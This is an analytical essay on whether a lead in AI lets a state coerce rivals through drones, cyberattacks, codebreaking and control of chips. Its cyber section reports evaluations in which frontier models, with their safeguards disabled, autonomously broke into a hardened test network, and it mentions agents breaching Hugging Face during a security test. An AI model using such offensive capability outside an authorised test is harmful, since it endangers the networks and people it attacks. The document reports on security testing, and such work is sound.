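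In a RAND report on AI and future warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) divide war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won*, the report's central finding is that a large force of cheap drones would beat a smaller force of better ones.

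The reasoning goes back to Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who modelled combat during the First World War. Suppose 100 expensive drones meet 300 cheap ones, and each expensive drone destroys opponents four times as fast. If every drone can fire at any opponent, a fleet's strength is the effectiveness of each drone multiplied by the square of the number of drones, because a larger fleet fires more and spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. The expensive fleet's strength is 4 × 100², or 40,000, and the cheap fleet's is 300², or 90,000. The cheap fleet wins with about 224 drones left. The expensive drones would have to be nine times as effective as the cheap ones to make the fight even.

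Numbers count for less if each drone can only fight one opponent at a time. Strength is then effectiveness multiplied by number, so the expensive fleet wins by 400 to 300. AI could make numbers matter more often by coordinating a swarm's fire. It also removes the need for a pilot for every drone, which has limited how many drones an army can use at once.

However, cheap drones don't obviously favour the country with the best frontier models. A small drone can fly itself with a far simpler model, and the size of a fleet depends on factories. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it might gain more from autonomous fleets than the United States would, even if American laboratories stayed ahead in AI.

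The benefit of using AI to find targets depends on what else is in short supply. Suppose an air force can carry out 300 strikes a day, but its analysts can find and check only 100 targets. AI that tripled the analysts' pace would triple the number of strikes, but any further speedup would add none until the air force bought more aircraft and bombs. The defender can also hide its equipment and build decoys, as it can with nuclear missile launchers.

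AI could let a headquarters direct thousands of units at once, or let each unit keep operating alone when the enemy jams its radio. Better planning and logistics would probably help attackers most, because they have to supply an army in foreign territory. For example, software that predicts which trucks will break down can let the same number of trucks keep more soldiers fighting, though it would not have solved supply problems as severe as those of Napoleon's army in Russia.

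It is less clear whether all this makes attack easier. In Ukraine, drones that constantly watched the front made it hard for either army to gather troops for an assault, and after 2022 the front moved slowly. A country such as Vietnam could use cheap drones in the same way to make itself harder to invade, even if it had to buy them abroad. It would have more trouble stopping a stronger neighbour from bombing it.

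### The 2026 war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American military used Maven, a Palantir software system that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and uses AI to help identify targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

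We can't safely credit much of that number to AI. Planners can draw up the target list for the first day of a war well in advance, so fast targeting should matter least on that day and most later, when the enemy has moved its launchers. Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence in June 2025. The United States had also managed air attacks on this scale before Maven existed. In March 2003, it and its allies flew more than 1,000 sorties against Iraq in a single day. To measure what AI added in 2026, we would need to know how many targets the same aircraft and missiles would have hit without it.

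Hitting targets is also different from getting Iran to agree to something. Before the war, the United States demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and moved ships and aircraft into the region to back up the demand. Iran refused, so by Sechser and Fuhrmann's standard of full compliance without force, the threat had failed before Maven helped strike any targets.

The bombing did not quickly make Iran agree to give up enrichment. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his government survived. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states, and it almost stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran had still not agreed when the two sides reached a ceasefire in April.

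Two of the six conditions for a successful threat help explain this. First, Iran could retaliate. Many of its drones cost tens of thousands of dollars, while an American Patriot interceptor costs several million, which gave Iran an advantage in numbers despite its weaker AI. Second, Iran's leaders had little reason to think that complying would make them safe, because President Trump had urged Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended. Better targeting makes an attack more harmful, but this gives a country no reason to comply if it expects to be attacked anyway.

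Superior air power has won concessions elsewhere. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, until its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdrew his forces from Kosovo. NATO lost nobody in combat, Yugoslavia could do little harm to NATO's members, and the terms left Milošević in office. But NATO had expected him to give way within days, and historians still argue over how much Russian pressure and the prospect of an invasion contributed. The outcome seems to have differed from Iran's more because the demand was different and Yugoslavia could do little to retaliate than because of how quickly either attacker found its targets.

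### Cheap attacks on a hardened network

Cyberattacks depend more directly on frontier models than drones do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less strategically than people expected. He thinks AI will change this mainly by easing the shortage of human experts, which has been the biggest limit on those results.

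The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every run they completed. That network was much better protected than the simulated company's, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

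The attacks were also cheap. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a government could buy a thousand runs for $168,000.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. Some of its security features were off, its software lacked recent updates, and a set-up error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. It was also smaller and simpler than most real networks and, unlike them, used no cloud services.

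Of these conditions, the missing safeguards matter least for a state, because a government that controlled a laboratory could remove the safeguards itself. The missing defenders matter more, because an intruder who needs 15 hours may not have that long if somebody is watching. But AISI noted that larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results, and a government could supply both.

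GPT-6 Astra did less well against real software and hardware. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

On AISI's network, though, the two newer models succeeded in every attempt, while the older one never did. A fairly small lead in AI could therefore greatly change which networks a state can enter, at least until its rival has a similar model.

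### Can ordinary precautions keep attackers out?

A week before AISI published its result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more reassuring. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

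The two findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. The NCSC described attacks that had already happened, many of which relied on cheap open models or on resold access to commercial ones. AISI tested two of the strongest models available, without safeguards. A state leading in AI would be more like AISI's attacker, so the NCSC's experience up to November is weak evidence about how well a country could resist such a state. After the AISI result, the NCSC itself published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

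Good practice is also hard to achieve everywhere. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, but a hospital that lets an AI change its network to stop an intruder risks harming patients if the AI is wrong.

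Scholars have long disagreed about whether computer networks favour attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a 2025 review, finds that scholarly opinion leans that way, but without a consensus. AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers find them. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

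Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI will help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. In one of its examples, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. Hugging Face detected them almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents. The forecast fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. But the long-term advantage would go to countries that can use good AI to defend themselves, and a state far behind might have to buy that protection from the leader or its companies.

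### Why a secret weakness makes a poor threat

Suppose a state has found a way to shut down a neighbour's power grid. It could use this in a surprise attack, or keep quiet and spy. But if it wants a concession, it has to convince the neighbour that the danger is real, and the more it reveals to do so, the easier it becomes for the neighbour to find and repair the weakness. By contrast, a government can display a bomber at an air show without making it easier to shoot down.

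In the earlier island example, the target gives way because refusing would add 40 to its expected losses and the island is worth only 20. If the threat gives the target an 80 percent chance of repairing its network before the deadline, refusing adds only 8, so it keeps the island. A vague threat has a similar effect if the target thinks the state is 80 percent likely to be bluffing. This problem is worse for compellence than for deterrence, because the time a target needs to comply is also time to make repairs.

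An AI lead could give the coercer many weaknesses to exploit instead of one. If it had ten separate ways to cause the blackout, and the target had an 80 percent chance of blocking each, at least one would still work 89 percent of the time. The target would then do better to give way. But this assumes that the repairs succeed or fail independently. The target might block all ten at once by disconnecting the grid's controls from the internet or running the grid by hand.

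A leader could also show how good its AI is at hacking without revealing how it would attack a particular country. Tests like AISI's do this to some extent, since their published results show what a model can do but not where any particular company's network is weak. A government that had seen its rival's AI break into one network after another might believe a threat against its power grid without further proof. It would also have a strong reason to improve its defences before it was threatened.

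Criminals avoid the problem by attacking first. In a ransomware attack, they lock a company's data and then sell it the key. In 2021 the operator of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, paid hackers about $4.4 million. Fixing the original weakness doesn't unlock the data, so the hackers lose little by announcing the attack. A state could likewise disable a rival's banks and then make demands. But while a company may well pay a few million dollars to reopen, a government told to give up territory would have to weigh that lasting loss against a temporary loss of service. It could also strike back.

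States have more often used cyberattacks to cause disruption without making any demand. Around 2010, the Stuxnet program, which experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Neither government announced the attack or told Iran what would prevent another. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching. The attack may have delayed its progress, but Iran made no concession.

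### Codebreaking as an advantage in bargaining

Codebreaking depends on secrecy even more than sabotage does, because a government that learns a rival can read its messages will change its codes. It can still be very useful to the side that keeps it secret.

In the example where the prize is 100 and fighting costs each side 5, B keeps between 25 and 35 after the unequal deal, depending on how well it bargains. If A could read B's messages, it would know the least B would accept and could hold out for nearly 75. B might lose almost 10 this way without knowing why.

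Codebreaking gave the United States an advantage over Japan at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Japan wanted a limit on its large warships equal to 70 percent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley read a telegram in which Tokyo told its delegates that they could accept 60 percent if they had to. The American negotiators insisted on 60 percent, and Japan accepted. Yardley described the operation in a 1931 book, and Japan strengthened its codes.

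AI may soon put a much larger advantage of this kind within reach. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had informed the American government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

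The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It was unclear whether all of them had paused. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and use it.

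American and Chinese banks rely on much of the same mathematics, so a state that finds a weakness in it has also found one in its own defences. If the state keeps the discovery secret, it can read its rival's messages, but its own remain exposed to anyone who makes the same discovery. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, so a third might soon. If the state warns its own companies, it also warns its rival. The American government gave up some of whatever spying advantage it might have had when it publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum standards.

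The warning does not remove the advantage at once. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many governments and companies will be slower. Changing codes also does not protect messages that a rival has already intercepted and stored, which it could read later if it broke the old codes.

The timing may still favor defenders. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its old cryptographic algorithms and can test the new ones before relying on them. His optimism depends on AI being unable to break the mathematics behind the new algorithms too.

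The companies also doubted that slowing research would help much. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that a slowdown won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a pause in one country protects its secrets only from theft, not from a rival that does the research itself.

### Which routes meet the six conditions?

Suppose a state leading in AI demands a disputed island from a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons. It could threaten to bomb the neighbour, to disrupt its networks or to exploit having broken its codes. The table applies the conversion checklist to each threat.

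| Condition | Conventional attack | Cyberattack | Codebreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the leader field it? | Yes, but adopting AI widely may take years | Yes, capable models already exist | Not yet, as far as anyone has disclosed |
| Can it beat the defences? | Often from the air, less surely on the ground | Likely on neglected networks, uncertain on watched ones | Only until the neighbour changes its codes |
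| Can the leader accept the retaliation? | Usually, but Iran did serious damage without nuclear weapons | Usually, if the damage is limited | Yes, since spying rarely provokes war |
| Will the neighbour believe the threat? | Yes, if it can see the forces | Doubtful without proof that helps it make repairs | Perhaps, but believing it is a reason to change codes |
| Will it believe that complying ends the threat? | Only if the demand is limited | Doubtful, because it can't check that the intruder has left | No, because the leader would go on reading |
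| Is the island worth less than the harm? | Probably, if the bombing would be heavy | Probably not, if services would soon return | Rarely |

Only the conventional threat has a good chance of meeting all six conditions. AI would contribute to it more through aircraft, drones and trained crews than through a frontier model, and the leader might have had those forces anyway.

The other two routes matter more as support for that threat. The leader could use broken codes to learn where the neighbour keeps its forces and how much it would concede, and could plan a cyberattack on the neighbour's air defences for the first hour of a war. The leader could keep both capabilities secret, because the neighbour would be giving way to the bombers it could see. The same combination would be much riskier against a nuclear power, because a government that suddenly lost its radar might suspect that a nuclear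 attack had begun.

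## Can an AI lead be used for economic coercion?

If the neighbour's companies relied on the leader's chips and models, the leader could press for the disputed island by threatening to cut off the supply. It might not even need a threat if AI made its economy grow so fast that it eventually outproduced the rest of the world. Nuclear weapons give a state little protection against either kind of pressure, because it would not start a nuclear war over a cancelled export licence.

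### Hubs and chokepoints

A country can put economic pressure on another that buys something important from it and can't easily buy it elsewhere. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks instead at the networks that carry money, goods and information around the world. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that everyone already uses. SWIFT, a system banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew from about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 to 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016.

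A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Each requires suitable domestic laws as well as control of the hub. When they wrote, the United States could make its internet companies hand over data but had no institutions for making them cut off another country. States that share control of a hub may also have to act together. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, so the United States needed European help to get it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

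That pressure, along with sanctions that cut Iran's oil exports by about half, led Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed sanctions, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. A state that reimposes sanctions on a target that has complied will find it harder next time to persuade its target that complying ends the threat.

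In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Edward Fishman argues that a country needs a near monopoly, rather than just a large market share, to create a chokepoint. The American company Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts.

### Chips, cloud computing and models

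American control over AI chips depends on allies. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States therefore had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and they agreed in 2023.

Cutting off chip sales also works slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running. Cloud computing, in which customers rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, is better suited to coercion. The supplier can cut a customer off in minutes and restore the service when the customer complies. It can also see who is renting and how much, which gives its government a source of intelligence as well as a way to deny access. The same is true of the strongest models, if customers can only reach them through the developer's servers.

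But companies control these services, and a government may struggle to direct those companies. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to waive its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Some AI companies have already restricted access for Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking connections from China to its developer service in 2024, and Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership in 2025. Neither asked the Chinese government for anything in return, so these were refusals to supply rather than attempts at coercion. Chinese competitors quickly offered to take over OpenAI's customers.

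The American lead may have helped to start talks between the United States and China on AI. In May 2026 the two governments planned a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China would not be having the same discussions if it were ahead. But both countries would benefit from such a protocol, so the plan is weak evidence that the lead forced China to give anything up.

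### What American chip controls obtained

The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022 (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). At first it made no demand that China could meet to get the controls lifted. The controls were closer to what Schelling called brute force than to coercion, because they were meant to hold back Chinese computing power whatever China decided.

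In 2025 the United States relaxed an export control on AI chips to regain access to rare-earth magnets that it had recently been able to buy freely. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules. It let the sales resume in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal under which China would supply more of the magnets.

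It then offered China a better chip, the H200. The head of the American export-control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. About ten Chinese companies received clearance, but The Cipher Brief reported after the May 2026 summit in Beijing that none had taken delivery, because the Chinese government was steering them towards domestic chips. Threatening to withhold a product has little effect on a government that is already discouraging its companies from buying it.

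The companies themselves still wanted Nvidia's chips, and they could rent abroad the ones they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule restricts chip sales to overseas data centres and requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, and again it includes no demand for China to meet.

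Three days later, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The United States wanted China to buy more farm goods, ease its rare-earth controls and release two detained Americans. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year but only a fraction of the other farm goods. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level, and neither American was free. The United States had not publicly offered to lift the chip rule if China complied, so this does not count as a failed threat. But four years of controls had not given the United States enough leverage to get these fairly modest concessions.

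The clearest concession came from a friendly country, the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 and 2024, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to phase out Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. The demand was limited, the country had little reason to retaliate, and complying brought an obvious reward.

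### What Chinese rare-earth controls obtained

In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them. The shortage soon stopped factories. Ford had to close a Chicago plant temporarily in May, according to *Mutually assured recession*, a commentary from the asset manager Evli. By then American tariffs on China had reached 145 percent, and both governments agreed that month to cut their tariffs sharply.

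The relief did not last. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May and lifted the restriction in July, after China promised to approve more rare-earth exports. In late September it extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on the list. China responded in October with much wider rare-earth controls, some of which applied to goods made abroad. At the end of October the two countries agreed to a truce that suspended both the blacklist extension and the new rare-earth controls. Trump also lowered tariffs, while China agreed to resume soybean purchases and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

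China therefore obtained lower tariffs and the suspension of a new American restriction, though the older controls on the most advanced chips stayed in place. Farrell and Newman wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the United States was discovering what it was like to be the target of economic coercion.

China has also been careful not to give up its advantage. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters in a story carried by AsiaOne that China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. Fulfilling them gradually protects China if American policy hardens before the truce expires on 10 January. But American manufacturers also learn from it that concessions will not bring back a reliable supply, which gives them a strong reason to look for another one.

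### Why threats to withhold supplies lose force

A simple bargain shows how retaliation and substitutes weaken this kind of threat. Suppose A supplies B with chips, and B supplies A with rare earths. In this illustration, a chip embargo would cost B 12 and cost A 3 in lost sales. Retaliating with a rare-earth embargo would cost A another 10 and B another 2. Suppose also that A and B avoid the embargoes by agreeing on a payment that splits the avoided losses equally between them.

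| Situation | A's loss from the embargoes | B's loss from the embargoes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has no substitutes and cannot retaliate | 3 | 12 | B gives A 4.5 |
| B has substitutes that cut its loss from a chip embargo to 5 | 3 | 5 | B gives A 1 |
| B has no substitutes but can retaliate | 13 | 14 | B gives A 0.5 |
| B has substitutes and can retaliate | 13 | 7 | A gives B 3 |

In the last case, A does better by not starting the dispute. The United States was in a somewhat similar position in 2025, when it had better chips than China but could not quickly replace Chinese magnets.

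Substitutes are easiest to find for models. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and their developers cannot easily take back copies that have already been downloaded. These models are only some months behind the best ones, so a country that loses access to the best ones loses only those months of progress. That may be a small loss for a bank that uses AI to answer customers, but it could be a large one for a country defending its networks, since a few months separated the models that broke into AISI's hardest network from one that never could.

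A threatened country also starts building its own supply. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables and planned to use them against its enemies, so Germany worked on wireless. Pruet and colleagues point out that Germany's invention of the Haber-Bosch process reduced its need for imported saltpetre to make explosives. They note that researchers are now using AI to produce rare earths more efficiently and to look for substitutes. If this works, an AI lead could help a country weaken a rival's chokepoint as well as create its own.

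But new supplies take time to develop. Farrell and Newman expect hubs to resist change for years, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once. A new magnet factory needs trained workers and a source of refined metal, and China has spent years trying to match the chips made in Taiwan. A state that wants a concession should therefore expect to get the most from its first serious threat, because the target has not yet prepared.

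### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers a leading country that doesn't need to threaten anyone. His essay is tentative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

Countries have usually grown roughly exponentially. If two economies each grow by 3 percent a year, the larger one gains more in absolute terms, but the ratio between them never changes. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. An economy could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise as it got larger. He models this by making each economy's growth rate proportional to its size:

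Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the time in years and k is a constant that sets how fast the economy grows. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and the other countries, trading freely among themselves, have 40 percent. If k is 0.001, the leader initially grows 6 percent a year and the others grow 4 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
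|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it cannot hold for long. Davidson claims that growth might follow such a path until it reached physical limits, by which time the leader could be far ahead. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

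If the United States started with 25 percent of world output and the other countries traded with each other, they would grow faster together than the United States could alone. To outgrow everyone else, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, either on its own or in a bloc with allies, and the United States and its allies already have that much.

Davidson thinks the United States could also produce more than half of world output on its own. He says that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The American share can't rise eightfold from 25 percent, but the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's could, from one third to eight thirds, which would bring the share to about 73 percent. The comparison seems generous, because on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates,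 Britain's share only about tripled between 1700 and 1870. Tripling the American ratio would leave the United States near one half.

The White House is also interested in the comparison. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from historian Kenneth Pomeranz's term for Europe pulling ahead of China economically, and reviews the steps Trump is taking to keep the American lead in AI.

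### Copying, suppliers and resources

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that a break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged, and that a few bad months would matter little if economies were doubling every year. But the leader would suffer more than others if its hardest-to-replace suppliers were abroad.

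Davidson finds copying a more serious objection to the idea that a country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Imitating something is easier than inventing it, and countries such as Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology from richer ones. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. An American AI might teach a German company to build advanced robots in Germany, where the German government could tax them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort of this kind.

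A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, disagreed in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The commenter argued that if the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster than usual, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that other countries would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing if both sides used similar systems. He accepted that a six-month lag could make copying too slow during the fastest period of AI progress, but thought others might catch up afterwards if building factories and robots took many more years.

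They also disagreed about how much foreign companies could charge for their help. ASML might refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the leader's rival instead. The critic thought a superintelligent AI would find a way around ASML, perhaps by hiring its suppliers or stealing its data. Theft would surely be aggressive, and a long campaign to keep technology from the rest of the world might be too. Outgrowing others was attractive because it broke no international norms. If it requires such a campaign, the leader faces the same problem as any state that withholds supplies, because others can retaliate and make their own supplies.

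Davidson also argues that a country could extend its lead by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest in space could have a far larger economy than everyone else. This would make a temporary lead permanent, because the energy would already be claimed by the time other countries copied its technology. But a country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the energy. Davidson leaves open whether being first would let it claim more.

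### Why economic pressure should cause less fear than force

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) describes what a state gets from its position in a network as "a bargaining advantage". In Fearon's terms, this advantage helps the state win more of what is in dispute, but does not eliminate the other side. The target can refuse to concede and accept the embargo, so it should never give up more than it would lose under the embargo.

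This limit affects which deals a state can safely sign. In the 20–10 deal, B ended with 60 when fighting cost 30, because A could not profit from war. Suppose the deal also made B dependent on A's technology, and A could later threaten an embargo that would reduce B's total by 6. B would still end with at least 54, more than the 50 it would have without the deal. B should refuse only if the embargo could reduce its total by more than 10. When fighting cost only 5, the same deal left B with between 35 and 45. On Powell's reasoning, a rival that can only withhold supplies should therefore usually cause less fear than one that could profitably attack.

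The exception is a country that cannot function without what its rival supplies. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil and demanded that it withdraw from China. Japan, whose navy would soon have run out of fuel, attacked instead. No country depends on foreign AI that heavily today, but one that ran its power grid and hospitals on rented models might come closer.

Countries can also grow richer while a leader outgrows them. In the growth example, the other countries' share of world output falls from 40 percent to 2 percent, but their output almost triples. The states in Powell's model would have little reason to mind this if the leader could never use its wealth against them.

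The leader could use some of its wealth to buy arms, however. If its economy were nine times the size of its rival's and it spent 3 percent of its output on defence, the rival would have to spend 27 percent to match it. The Soviet Union kept up militarily with the United States, whose economy was perhaps twice as large, by spending about 15 percent of its output, already a heavy burden. The leader would still have to overcome any nuclear deterrent its rival had.

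The speed of growth would affect how dangerous this was. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind in AI and must decide whether to attack its rival's AI programme or wait. It has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but attacking first becomes more tempting if they suddenly bring a decisive advantage. Economic growth normally gives other countries years to respond. But in the example, the leader needs 15 years to go from 60 to 86 percent of world output and only another 18 months to reach 98 percent. A rival that waited for clear proof it was being outgrown might have very little time left to respond.

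## Does an AI lead last long enough to be used?

An AI lead helps a state coerce a rival only if the state can turn it into something usable before the rival catches up, copies it or stops it. Today's leads in AI models last only months, while armed forces can take years to adopt a new technology. In Davidson's growth example, the leading country takes 15 years to pull far ahead.

The rival has to put its own models to use as well, which gives the leader some extra time. Suppose a state's models are seven months ahead, and both countries need five years to turn a new model into a working weapon. The state then has the weapon to itself for seven months. If the rival needs only four years, it gets the weapon five months before the leader does, even though its laboratories are behind. The time for which the leader alone has the weapon is

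window = lead + rival's conversion time − leader's conversion time

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of the American lead measure the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

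Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, found that the answer depended on the index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the lag of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

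| Estimate | Chinese models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, 93 days by 3 December |

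Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which makes its estimate more convincing. Stanford's AI Index used another measure and, according to Business Today (2026), declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

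The lead also varies by field. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. For a government worried about coercion, the gap in cyber ability matters more than how well the model designs web pages.

All these figures compare models the public can use, but a government might have access to better ones. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it in April. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

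Other countries may be closer to the frontier than their own laboratories are, because they can use open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A country such as Vietnam can download these models, although it still needs chips to run them.

### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

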